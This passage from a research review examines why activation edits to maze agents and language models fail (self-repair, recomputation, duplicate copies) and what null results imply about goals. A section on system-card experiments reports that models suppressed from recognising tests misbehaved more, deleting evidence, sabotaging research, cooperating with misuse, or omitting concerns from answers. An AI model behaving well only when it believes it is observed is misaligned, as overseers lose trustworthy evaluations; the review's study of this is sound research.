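Spies and colleagues did not test for redundancy. Researchers could do so by removing a connection's feature in Terry and checking whether later layers restore the connection, either at its semicolon or at the start-of-path token. If the connection returns, they could repeat the removal while also replacing the activations at the tokens for its two squares. If the connection then stays absent, those tokens were probably the source of the recovery.

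The researchers suggest that Terry may rely more on the presence of cues for a connection than on their absence. This doesn't fully explain the result, because if Terry used a passage only when its cue was present, setting the cue to zero should close the passage. The suggestion works only if Terry sometimes moves between neighboring squares without any cue that they are connected.

Some maze-solving transformers produce paths that go through walls. On one set of loop-free mazes, the larger network that Ivanitskiy and colleagues studied reached the target 99.2 percent of the time, but only 84.0 percent of its paths avoided crossing walls. It must therefore have reached the target by going through a wall in at least 15 percent of the mazes. Such a network might go through a removed passage as it does other walls. Terry probably crosses walls less often, since it solved 94.3 percent of its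 mazes.

The asymmetry may also come from the edits themselves. In a complete five-by-five maze, adding a passage writes its feature at 24 semicolons, each at the highest value observed, so later heads can read it from many more positions than they could for a normal connection. Removing a passage changes little except at its own semicolon, because the feature is almost always zero elsewhere.

The strength of the added feature also matters. Most edits worked less well when the researchers set added features to a fixed value of 10. For one of Terry's features, that was more than twice its natural maximum of 4.7. A fairer comparison would add the feature at only one semicolon, at its average strength.

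### Related asymmetries in language models

Later studies have found similar asymmetries in other networks, though they don't establish what happens in Terry. *World Modeling in Transformers* cites the maze study, but its own position edits replace the old location with the new one, so their success doesn't show how well adding or removing a location would work alone.

*Many Are My Names* (2026) makes the most direct case for redundancy. It studies the features that make a language model write as an assistant or as a fictional character. In a preliminary check, ablating a single feature rarely changed the associated behavior. The paper explains that the autoencoder may split one representation across several features, and that the model may derive the same information again from another token. Adding a signal avoids both problems. The study also shifted the model's writing style by pushing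 features in the negative direction, so in Terry, pushing a connection's feature below zero might close a passage that setting it to zero leaves open.

Removing a feature can also affect the model without changing its path. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) examined features that each promote one word or word fragment. Setting these features to zero lowered the logit of that token in all eight combinations of model and autoencoder, but in some combinations the token's rank among the possible outputs often changed little. The paper takes a stable rank as a sign that other features compensate, but it could also mean that the ablated feature contributed little. Measuring the logits for Terry's next step would similarly show whether a removal that left the path unchanged had still weakened the original route.

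Information in the input may be particularly hard to suppress. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) steered language models between copying an answer from the prompt and recalling one from training. Making a model copy took only a weak edit and worked at any of the three token positions tested. Making it recall worked at only one position, where the edit interfered with the model's attention to the answer in the prompt. This resembles the maze result, since removing a passage also requires the network to disregard something in its input.

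In other cases, removing something works better than adding it. In *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), edits to a language model often made the original answer disappear without producing the intended new one. Even editing the same number of random features at matching depths suppressed the original answer in 74 to 88 percent of cases in most subject areas, but almost never produced the new one.

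These results are compatible with the maze study because the two studies define success differently. The language-model study counted how often the old answer disappeared separately from how often the new one appeared. In the maze test, a removal succeeds only if the network avoids the removed passage and finds another valid route, so Terry may have abandoned the original route in some of the failed cases. Scoring the two steps separately would show how often Terry kept using the removed passage, and only those cases would suggest that a record of the passage survived the edit.

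## Large language models that recover from an edit while writing

Each token a language model writes becomes part of its input, so if an edit makes the model write something wrong, it can read the mistake and react to it. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered models' activations toward unrelated concepts while the models answered questions. One model, Llama-3.3-70B, sometimes broke off, wrote that it had made a mistake and returned to the question, even though the steering continued.

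### Pushing an unrelated concept into every token

The researchers used 38 prompts to ask for explanations, such as how to organize a closet or calculate a probability. They steered the model by adding the direction of one sparse autoencoder feature to the residual stream at every token of the answer. They chose features with concrete meanings and, for each prompt, excluded the 100 most active when the model answered without steering.

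A weak push had little effect and a strong one produced gibberish, so the researchers set the strength separately for each feature, aiming for first attempts that averaged 30 points out of 100. Another language model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, scored the attempts. It also divided each answer into attempts wherever the edited model explicitly started over, with a phrase such as "wait, that's not right".

In one example, researchers asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate probability while strengthening a feature for body positions. The model wrote about standing, sitting and lying, which scored 0, then wrote that it had made a mistake and gave an explanation that scored 75. The second attempt still included a stray reference to a law of optics, so the edit still had some effect.

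Llama-3.3-70B started over in 7.4 percent of 4,877 answers. In about half of these, or 3.8 percent of all answers, its last attempt scored higher than its first. Such improvements occurred in less than 1 percent of answers from each of the other four models, Llama-3.1-8B and three Gemma 2 models. Without steering, the models never started over in 7,892 answers, which is strong evidence that steering caused the restarts. Directions made from Wikipedia articles gave a similar rate of 3.6 percent, so the effect doesn't depend on autoencoder features.

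The difference between models could come from size, architecture or training. The measure also misses answers in which the model returns to the topic without saying so. The researchers tried a second judge to detect these recoveries but dropped it, because a human rater gave an average of only 3.3 out of 10 to the answers it had scored 8 or higher.

### What triggers a restart

The model could be reacting to the disturbance in its activations or to the off-topic text it has written. To separate these possibilities, McKenzie and colleagues took the first 500 to 2,000 characters of off-topic answers written under steering and gave each excerpt to the same model, without steering, as the start of its own answer.

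The unsteered model started over in 7.0 to 13.5 percent of cases, depending on passage length, and about 95 percent of these restarts improved the answer. When the researchers used the same prompts but steered the model throughout, it started over in 2 to 3 percent of cases, and about half of those restarts improved the answer.

Off-topic text is enough to trigger a restart, so these results can be explained without a mechanism that detects the edit itself. The evidence that steering makes restarts rarer is weaker. The comparison used prompts that had produced long off-topic passages, which excluded cases where the model corrected itself early. In the main experiment, the steered model restarted 7.4 percent of the time, which is within the range for the unsteered model.

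### Why the model stays on topic afterward

Once the model has returned to the question, its new on-topic text could keep it there. McKenzie and colleagues tested this on 447 recoveries. They scored the relevance of text written under steering in three conditions:

| Text scored | Average score |
|---|---|
| Steered answer with nothing before it | 8.7 |
| Steered continuation of an on-topic passage written without steering | 30.4 |
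| The model's own steered text after correcting itself | 54.5 |

The supplied passage was as long as the model's text after the correction. It raised the score by 21.8 points, just under half of the 45.8 points by which the model's own text exceeded the first condition. The researchers suggest that an explicit correction may be a stronger cue than ordinary on-topic text, or that self-correction may engage other mechanisms in the model.

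Selection could also explain part of the gap. The paper counts a restart as a recovery only if the last attempt scored higher than the first, so the 54.5 apparently comes from answers selected because they improved. The continuations of the supplied passages were not filtered this way. A fairer test would generate new continuations from the point of each restart, whether or not the original restart succeeded.

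### The 26 features

To find features involved in restarts, the researchers shuffled the model's normal answers so that each followed the wrong question. They found 26 features whose activity differed between matching and mismatched pairs.

Setting all 26 features to zero during steering reduced restarts from 7.4 to 5.5 percent of answers, a fall of 25 percent. Ablating random features with similar activity did not reduce restarts. This is good evidence that the 26 features contribute to restarts, but three-quarters of the restarts remained. On 20 new questions, restarts also fell, from 23 to 14 in about 240 answers, and successful recoveries fell from 12 to 9, but these counts are too small to add much evidence.

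McKenzie and colleagues claim only that the features, as a group, contribute to explicit self-correction. They had called the features "off-topic detectors" but dropped the name after reviewers commented on it. Only about half of the features were clearly more active on off-topic text. The automatically generated labels are unreliable, and several refer to formatting or transitions. Ablating only the features that were more active on off-topic text reduced recoveries, but so did ablating only the others, which would be surprising if the set simply detected off-topic text.

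### Written text as a route of recovery

In layer-level self-repair, later layers offset an edit during a single forward pass (one run through the network's layers). Llama-3.3-70B's recovery extends over many passes, with the text it generates connecting one pass to the next.

The researchers steered the model at layer 33 of 80, which changes the activations at that layer and later ones. Earlier layers never receive the altered activations, even at later tokens, so they process the question and the partial answer as they normally would. The edit can affect them only through the words the model writes, and when those words are off topic, they are also evidence that something has gone wrong. Othello-GPT could similarly recompute the true board from earlier moves, but an edit to its internal board did not add a visible mistake to its input.

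This makes it harder to edit a fact in an agent that reasons in writing. Suppose the agent has written "the cheese is in the top left" before a researcher changes its internal record of the location to the bottom right. The agent can still draw on that sentence, and on the original description of the maze, when it generates each later token. The researcher would have to change the text too, or check that the agent's later reasoning refers to the new location.

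Instructions in the text also affect how often a model recovers. Telling Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic increased restarts from 7.4 to 31.7 percent. The share of restarts that improved the answer stayed about the same.

### Suppressing the belief that it is being tested

A model's good behavior in a safety test is less reassuring if it depends on the model recognizing the test. Researchers have therefore suppressed models' internal representations of being tested to see whether the models then behave worse. Anthropic reports such experiments in several system cards, the documents it publishes with new models.

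Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, from September 2025, describes an experiment with 100 invented scenarios in which the model could misbehave, for example by deleting evidence against itself. More than 80 percent of the time, the unedited model said it might be in a test, and it never misbehaved. The researchers then steered against 14 directions, one at a time, at every token. Ten were autoencoder features, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". The other four came from pairs of prompts, such as one describing a test and one describing an ordinary conversation.

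Steering against any of the 14 directions made the model mention a test less often. Misconduct rose to at most 8 to 9 percent, and stayed between 0 and 5 percent for most directions. Steering with ten random features at the same strength produced no misconduct, which is good evidence that the increase was not just a result of disturbing the network. Without any edit, the older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11 percent of the scenarios.

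The effect varied between tests. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, misconduct rose from zero to a few percent. In scenarios about financial crime, where the unedited model mentioned a test only 10 percent of the time, misconduct stayed at zero. Anthropic concluded that the model's good conduct depended partly on recognizing tests.

Two later cards describe similar experiments, in which a second model invented scenarios and conversed with the model under test. Anthropic steered an early version of Claude Mythos Preview for a card published in April 2026, and Claude Mythos 5 for its *System Card* (2026) of June. In both cases the researchers steered against three directions at every layer:

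| Model | How often it mentioned a test | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | fell for all 14 directions | rose from 0 to at most 8–9% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | fell for all three directions | rose moderately, mostly as cooperation with misuse |
| Claude Mythos 5 | fell clearly for one direction of three | rose for two, most clearly for the same one |

The Mythos 5 experiment used 200 scenarios and a tenth of the steering strength used for Mythos Preview. The direction with the clearest effect came from descriptions of agents that behave differently when observed. The researchers also tried five control directions from unrelated sentence pairs, such as a train arriving and a train leaving. The card describes the controls' effects on misconduct as "of comparable or smaller magnitude", so the evidence that the direction's content mattered is weaker here than in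 the Sonnet 4.5 experiment.

In the Mythos 5 runs with the largest effects, the model often identified a problem with a request in its written reasoning, but then went ahead with the request or left the problem out of its final answer. Anthropic suggests that recognizing a test may matter more for whether the model acts on a concern than for whether it notices one.

### Whether the belief stayed suppressed

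To check the suppression, all three cards report how often the model mentioned a test. This measure can partly detect recovery later in the text, since a model that worked out again that it was in a test might say so. But a model can treat a scenario as a test without mentioning it, and Anthropic suggests that some of the Sonnet 4.5 directions may relate more to mentioning the test than to recognizing it.

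Anthropic looked for unstated test awareness in Mythos Preview using a model trained to describe activations in words. In the unsteered audits, 7.6 percent of turns showed some test awareness, most of it unstated. For Mythos 5, the researchers compared such descriptions with probes and with Mythos 5's own answer when asked afterward how likely it was that the conversation had been a test. The three measures agreed only weakly.

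None of the three cards reports these measurements for the steered runs, so they don't show whether the belief stayed suppressed in later layers or the model inferred it again from the scenario as it wrote. Steering at every layer and token makes recovery harder, much as repeated edits did in Othello-GPT, but the text still contains the details that revealed the test. Misconduct stayed at zero in the financial-crime test, which could mean that good conduct there did not depend on the belief or that the belief survived the steering.

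The Mythos 5 probes would not settle this if applied to the steered runs, because they measure the same three directions that the researchers steered against. Their readings could fall even if the model still represented the test in some other way. Descriptions of the activations would be a more independent check, especially if researchers compared early and late tokens.

Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 also describes activations in words, but its section on the model's internals reports no suppression experiment. These descriptions, all from an early version of the model, include cases where the model apparently represented the situation as a test and still took an unauthorized action.

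### Tests with a known answer, and changes to the text

Suppressing a belief is easier to judge when researchers know how the model would act without it. Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, trained a model to add type hints, which are notes about kinds of data, to its Python code more often during tests than in ordinary use. Steering made it write code during tests as it did in ordinary use. Suppressing the belief therefore changed the behavior of interest, although a trained coding habit may be easier to change than behavior that depends on many cues.

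*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, with the same approach, suppressing test awareness did not increase measured self-preservation in either of the two models that the researchers steered. They checked the suppression by counting keywords in the models' text, which again leaves unstated awareness unmeasured. The researchers could not feasibly steer Claude 4.5 Haiku, which had the highest rate of test awareness in the study, at 42.6 percent of cases.

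Changing the text can work better than changing activations. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) examines a model that produces a marker more often when a prompt resembles a test. Adding a statement that the scenario was not an evaluation reduced the marker almost to zero on every dataset, while steering the model's activations was less effective. A model could still respond as if it were being tested, despite such a statement, if the rest of the scenario looked artificial.

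Researchers can also remove the cues that tip a model off to a test. For version 2 of Petri, its automated tool for testing models' conduct, Anthropic rewrote scenarios to be more realistic and added a classifier to screen for realism. The changes reduced test awareness in Claude models by a median of 47.3 percent, and most of the models tested misbehaved at broadly similar rates with and without them. A model can't use removed cues to recover the belief that it is being tested, as it can when an edit leaves them in the text. But roughly half of the awareness remained, so the similar rates are only weak evidence that good conduct didn't depend on it.

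## What a failed edit can show about an agent's goals

Researchers could study an agent's goals much as Anthropic studied test awareness, by changing a fact in its world model that is relevant to the goal and checking whether the agent acts on the change. The cases so far show that such an edit can fail to change behavior even when the network uses the fact. The table compares these cases, listing the mechanism in the second column and rating the evidence for it in the third.

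| What researchers changed | What offset the change | Evidence | What made the change take hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small: three name mover heads | Backup components and counterweights | Strong | Removing the backup heads too |
| Chinchilla 7B: one attention layer | Counterweights in MLP layers; a backup or recomputation in a later attention layer | Strong for the counterweights, moderate for the rest | Not tested |
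| Pythia-410M: retrieval heads | Mostly counterweights, some backups | Strong | Freezing both kinds of head |
| Othello-GPT: one disc on the recorded board | Recomputation from earlier moves | Strong | Repeating the edit at later layers |
| Maze agent: recorded location of the cheese | Duplicate copies | Moderate | Moving the real cheese |
| Sokoban agent: planned route | Recomputation from the image and the rest of the plan | Moderate | Repeating the edit at every step |
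| Terry, the maze transformer: one passage closed | Possibly surviving copies or recomputation | Weak | Nothing found so far |
| Llama-3.3-70B: activations pushed off topic | Recomputation from the prompt and the model's own text | Moderate | Zeroing 26 features, in part |

Researchers found backups and counterweights when they removed parts of language models, but they found recomputation mostly when they changed what a network represented about its situation, as an experiment on goals would. Recomputation is probably the main danger for such experiments, because an agent usually keeps receiving images or text that contradict the edit.

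The table doesn't show how often edits fail in general, since researchers studied these cases partly because something offset the change. In TaxiGPT, the city-navigation network, a single edit usually worked.

### How far a null result lowers the probability of a goal

Let G be the hypothesis that the agent's behavior serves a goal involving the edited fact, and N the hypothesis that it does not. An edit "holds" if it changes the information the decision uses and the change lasts until the decision is made. Let $h$ be the probability that the edit holds.

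Suppose that G and N start out equally likely. If G is true and the edit holds, the behavior visibly changes 90 percent of the time. If G is true and the edit does not hold, assume for simplicity that nothing changes. If N is true, the behavior changes 5 percent of the time anyway, because any edit disturbs the network a little. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of G after a null result:

$$P(G \mid \text{no change}) = \frac{1 - 0.9h}{(1 - 0.9h) + 0.95}$$

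If the edit holds 90 percent of the time, the probability is 0.19 / (0.19 + 0.95), or about 17 percent. If the edit holds only 20 percent of the time, the probability is 0.82 / (0.82 + 0.95), or about 46 percent, barely below the starting point of 50 percent.

| Chance that the edit holds | G after no change | G after a change |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 17% | 94% |
| 50% | 37% | 90% |
| 20% | 46% | 78% |

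A change in behavior is informative even when edits rarely hold, because a change is rare under N. How informative it is depends on the 5 percent rate of change under N, which researchers have to measure with random edits. In the Sokoban experiments, random directions often sent the agent the long way in about 30 percent of levels. If the rate is 30 percent instead of 5, a change after an edit that holds 90 percent of the time raises the probability of G to only 73 percent.

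The 90 percent chance that the agent responds to a real change also needs measuring. If that chance is only 50 percent, a null result from an edit that holds 90 percent of the time leaves the probability of G at 37 percent instead of 17. A test in which the agent has little reason to act differently is therefore about as uninformative as a test with an unreliable edit.

Repeating the experiment has limited value, because a hidden copy that defeats the edit in one maze will probably defeat it in the next thousand. Suppose the edit either holds in every maze or in none, and that an edit that doesn't hold causes the same occasional random changes under G as under N. A long run of null results then rules out only the combination of G with an edit that holds. If G and N start out equally likely and the edit has a 20 percent chance of holding, the probability of G can never fall below 0.8 / 1.8,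 or 44 percent. With a 90 percent chance of holding, the minimum is 9 percent. To lower the probability further, a researcher has to improve the edit or show that it held.

### When a cause makes no difference

If editing a fact changes nothing, we might infer that the agent doesn't use that fact. This inference relies on a familiar idea about causes. In *Causation*, David Lewis (1973) described a cause as "something that makes a difference", meaning that without it, at least some of its effects would have been absent.

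This rule fails in two kinds of cases. In overdetermination, two causes are active and either alone would have produced the effect, as with duplicate copies. In preemption, one cause produces the effect, and a second would have produced it if the first had been absent. Mueller classifies GPT-2 small's backup heads and the hydra effect as preemption. That fits a true backup but not a counterweight, which was never a spare cause of the answer.

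Lewis handled preemption by looking for a chain of causes in which each step depends on the one before. Suppose a main head writes "Mary" to the residual stream, which suppresses a backup head. The answer doesn't depend on the main head, because the backup would replace it. But once the backup has been suppressed, the answer depends on the signal in the stream. The main head caused that signal and the signal caused the answer, so on Lewis's account the head caused the answer. Measuring a head's direct effect follows similar logic, since it holds later components fixed. This logic also suggests editing after the last component that could compensate, although in Othello-GPT an edit that late no longer affected the model's moves.

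Lewis (2004), in *Causation as Influence*, described a case that causal chains can't handle, which he called trumping. A sergeant and a major shout "Advance!" at the same moment, and the soldiers advance because they obey the higher rank. They would still have advanced if either officer had been silent, yet only the major's order caused it. A network could work the same way if a fresh image of the maze took priority over a stored record of it. Changing one officer's order to "Retreat!" shows whom the soldiers obey, while silencing one officer at a time does not. This is a reason to rewrite a fact in a network as well as ablate it.

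Later definitions of causation allow other conditions to be changed or held fixed when testing whether one event caused another. *Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl, 2008) discusses two fires approaching a house. Fire A burns it down, but fire B would have done so soon afterward. If firefighters had arrived after fire A but before fire B, whether the house burned down would have depended on fire A. So an effect can depend on its cause under other conditions even when it doesn't in the actual situation.

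Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, allows only one kind of contingency, in which some other variables stay at the values they actually had. Under this definition, $X = x$ causes an outcome $\varphi$ if both actually occurred and there is some other value $x'$ and some set of variables $W$, with actual values $w$, such that

$$[X \leftarrow x',\; W \leftarrow w]\;\neg\varphi$$

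Changing $X$ to $x'$ while holding $W$ at $w$ prevents the outcome. $X$ can contain several variables, but no unnecessary ones.

Applied to the maze agent with two records of the cheese, the definition separates a backup from a duplicate:

| | Actual values | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| B is a backup | A says "left", B is blank | Blank A, hold B blank | The agent goes right, so A is a cause |
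| B is a duplicate | A and B both say "left" | Change A, hold B at "left" | The agent still goes left, so A alone is not a cause |
| B is a duplicate | A and B both say "left" | Change A and B | The agent goes right, so A and B together are a cause |

Freezing can therefore expose a backup, but exposing duplicates requires editing them together. Under Halpern's definition of causation, each duplicate is part of a cause. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (September 2026) uses this definition in its method. It also reviews a refinement in which a cause is a necessary element of a set that suffices for the outcome. Under that refinement, each duplicate is a cause because it would suffice by itself.

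### Reading the fact again

The most direct way to check an edit is to read the edited fact again in later layers or at later steps. In Othello-GPT, this check showed that the network again represented the disc in its original color one layer after the edit. If the edited value lasts until the network has made its decision, the network probably didn't overwrite that copy of the fact, although other copies may still hold the original value.

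A probe can make an edit look more successful than it was. Taufeeque and colleagues changed the Sokoban agent's activations until the probe's score reached a chosen value, so the same probe had to report success whether or not the agent used the new information. In a transformer this can continue for several layers, because the inserted vector stays in the residual stream until something removes it. For a stream $x$, a probe direction $p$ and an edit of strength $\alpha$, the score becomes

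$$p \cdot (x + \alpha p) = p \cdot x + \alpha \lVert p \rVert^2$$

The last term raises the score even if no later component reads the edit. A separately trained probe doesn't necessarily solve this, since it may have learned nearly the same direction.

Reading a consequence that the network should work out from the edited fact is more convincing. Examples are the rest of the route after Bush and colleagues' Sokoban edits, and the new board after Baldwin changed whose turn it was in Othello-GPT. The inserted vectors did not contain these consequences, so the networks must have computed them.

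Even when an edit changes a later representation that matters for a network's output, the output can stay the same. Mueller borrows an example in which a boulder rolls toward a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but would also have survived if there had been no boulder.

### Changing the real input

A positive control is a test that should produce a change if the experiment can detect one. Moving the real cheese gave Mini and colleagues a positive control. If the control changes the agent's behavior and the edit does not, the problem is with the edit. If neither has an effect, the agent may be indifferent to the object in that situation, and the failed edit adds little evidence.

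The control is also ambiguous, because the agent might respond to a change in the image that has nothing to do with the goal. Researchers also can't always create the real situation. To find out what a model does when it believes nobody is testing it, they would need a situation it doesn't recognize as a test, and they often edit the belief because they can't create one.

Some experiments have no working control. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), a nonlinear probe used a representation formed while a model reasoned to predict how settled the model was on one action, with a rank correlation of 0.77 on new data. The researchers then added a direction associated with a particular action. This changed the model's action to the intended one in 3.6 percent of cases, the same rate as adding a random direction of the same size.

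The paper does not conclude that the representation is irrelevant. It notes that the edits covered only particular layers and directions, and that no direction known to work was available for this model. This caution seems right, because a known working direction would have let the researchers show that their method could change the model's actions at all. Without that check, the result is good evidence against this way of editing but weak evidence about whether the model uses the representation.

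### Editing every site together

Editing every place that might hold the fact leaves no unedited copy in those places and gives later layers less information from which to recompute it. Grid-navigation experiments on GPT-OSS-20B show why this can be necessary. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* reports that copying in activations from another grid changed the model's action probabilities only when done at all layers at once, and only at the tokens describing the grid or at the token just before the action.

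Replacing the final activations at the token just before the action succeeds because the model computes its action from them. The edit copies the other run's answer, whatever the model represents about the goal, so it is the extreme case of a broad edit writing the action directly. Replacing all layers at the grid tokens also succeeds, and this is more informative because the model still has to choose an action from the new grid. But this edit is close to changing the grid in the prompt, so it shows that the model uses the grid, but not where it records the goal.

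Editing neurons together can also reveal a shared role that editing them separately understates. In models where two neurons carried the true-or-false signal, Ahmad and colleagues found that slightly weakening both changed later components by more than the sum of the changes from weakening each alone. They attribute the difference to the untouched neuron, which still carried the signal when they weakened only one.

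### Removing or freezing what might compensate

If researchers suspect a backup, they can remove it when they remove or edit the main component. If the behavior changes only with the backup gone, that is evidence that the backup had been preserving it. Backups can be hard to find because a dormant one can look irrelevant in the intact network. Removing more components also generally does more damage, so researchers need to compare the result with random removals of the same size.

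Freezing a suspected component is less disruptive because it only stops the component from responding, but it can put the network in a state that would never arise naturally. Halpern discusses a railroad engineer who switches a train onto the right-hand of two tracks that later rejoin, so the train would have arrived either way. But if we imagine the switch set to the left while holding fixed that the train was not on the left-hand track, the train never arrives, so the engineer's action counts as a cause of its arrival. Halpern proposes discounting situations less normal than the actual one.

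A counterweight causes a related problem. Halpern describes a bodyguard who puts an antidote in someone's coffee, and an assassin who adds poison only because the antidote is there. If we hold the poison fixed, the antidote appears to save the person's life, but without the antidote there would have been no poison. Similarly, if we freeze a counterweight, removing the main component lowers the logit even if removing it would normally change nothing. A researcher could mistake this for evidence that the network's behavior depended on the component.

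Freezing random components for comparison doesn't solve this problem, so researchers also have to check whether the frozen component was already opposing the output.

### Varying the strength

An edit may fail because it is too weak, while one that is too strong can make an agent act randomly. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore searched for the best strength for each probe and settled on target scores between 10 and 40. Testing a range of strengths rules out a poorly chosen strength as the reason an edit failed.

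Trying several edit strengths and choosing the best one makes a successful edit look more reliable than it is, but it makes a null result more convincing, because the edit had several chances to work. The strengths should keep activations within the range that the network produces naturally. A change in behavior that appears only at extreme strengths may come from general disruption, so it is weak evidence about a goal.

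### Why a complete null result still carries weight

Self-repair is usually partial, as it was in Chinchilla 7B and Pythia-12B, so a network that uses the edited fact should often show some effect of the edit even if it makes the same choice. If the logits don't change either, it is more likely that the network doesn't use the fact than that it fully compensated for the edit.

The calculation above ignored this by assuming that an edit that doesn't hold changes nothing. Suppose instead that the researcher measures the margin between two actions, and that partial repair leaves a visible shift in 60 percent of the cases where the edit doesn't fully hold. For an edit that holds 20 percent of the time, the chance of no change under G falls from 82 to 34 percent:

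$$1 - (0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.6) = 0.34$$

A null result then lowers the probability of G to 26 percent instead of 46. The 60 percent is an invented figure. A more sensitive measure also picks up more irrelevant disturbance, and if random edits shift the margin 30 percent of the time, a null result lowers the probability only to 33 percent. Measuring the margin is still much more informative than recording only the chosen action.

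This reply is limited because repair is sometimes complete, as it was in Pythia-410M, and because most evidence for partial repair comes from removing components in language models. An agent that gets a fresh image before every move can in principle recover a fact completely. The reply is therefore stronger when researchers measure the same forward pass they edited than when they wait to see where the agent ends up.

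Searching by single edits might be especially likely to miss goals. Mueller argues against accepting a few missed redundant causes, because networks may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, and single edits would then systematically miss those kinds. Goals could be among them if networks store facts that matter for many decisions more redundantly, but none of the eight cases tests whether they do.

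### Which goal the edit tests

G covers many different goals, and they predict different responses to the same edit. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, ask what it would mean for a mouse in a maze to have the goal of eating cheese. Would it run after a replacement piece? Would it still go if it could eat the cheese only later? It is hard to distinguish one goal from a slightly more detailed version of it. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a measurement shows only how well a particular formal model fits the system.

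Suppose an agent goes to the top-right corner because cheese is usually there. Its behavior may serve the goal of getting cheese, but changing its record of where the cheese is now would have no effect. This null result makes "go wherever the cheese is recorded to be" less likely but does not count against "go where cheese usually is". If researchers state which moves each version of the goal predicts before they make the edit, the result can still distinguish between versions that predict different moves.

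Li and colleagues call a world model "local" if it explains a network's output only for some inputs. A goal can also be local. For example, the maze agent's pursuit of cheese depends on distance.

Rajcic and Søgaard also point out that a test can confuse pursuing a goal with being able to reach it. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) addresses this by comparing an agent's performance with what it could achieve by fully using its capabilities. A score of 1 means full use, and 0 means the agent does no better than chance. An agent that is bad at measuring blocks can therefore be fully goal-directed even if it builds a mediocre tower. Edit experiments need the same correction, since a network such as the maze transformer Stan can fail a test it couldn't have passed anyway.

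### Judging an agent's moves by its own map

Researchers can also look for an agent's goals without editing anything, by reading its map and checking whether its moves fit the map. The study of GPT-OSS-20B did this with a probe that labeled every square of a grid as wall, open, agent or goal. An agent that heads for the wrong square may be pursuing the right goal with a mistaken map.

Averaged over grid sizes, 82.5 percent of the model's moves were optimal on the map the probe decoded, compared with about 87 percent on the real grid. Among moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9 percent were right on the decoded map. The researchers take this as a sign that many errors come from an inaccurate map rather than from a lack of goal-directedness.

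This interpretation is plausible, but the evidence is modest. Overall, the real grid explained the moves better than the decoded one. A wrong move can also match an inaccurate decoded grid by chance, especially in open grids, where two of the four moves are often optimal. The decoded grid explained 88.4 percent of errors in fairly open grids but only 37.4 percent in the most maze-like ones. Shifting the decoded positions at random by similar distances would show how much agreement to expect by chance.

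When the researchers considered up to ten likely positions for the agent and the goal, the decoded maps explained more moves than the real grid did. The researchers suggest that the model plans with an uncertain estimate of where things are. But allowing more positions also makes any move more likely to count as optimal, so this comparison needs a similar control.

Self-repair can't interfere with this kind of test, because the test doesn't disturb the network. The test can't show whether the model uses the map, but it can still guide an edit. After the model had written its reasoning, the probe's accuracy fell from about 75 to 60 percent, while another probe's accuracy at predicting the next move rose from 41.5 to 66.5 percent. By then the model may have moved from representing the grid to representing its choice, so an edit to the goal's location might come too late.

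Changing the real grid revealed an influence that an edit to the goal's location could have missed. The researchers added a key that opened nothing. The model still picked it up in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its non-optimal moves went toward it. The researchers suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games. If so, its moves reflect both the goal in the prompt and an attraction to keys that was not part of the prompt, and a null result about the goal would not show whether that attraction exists.
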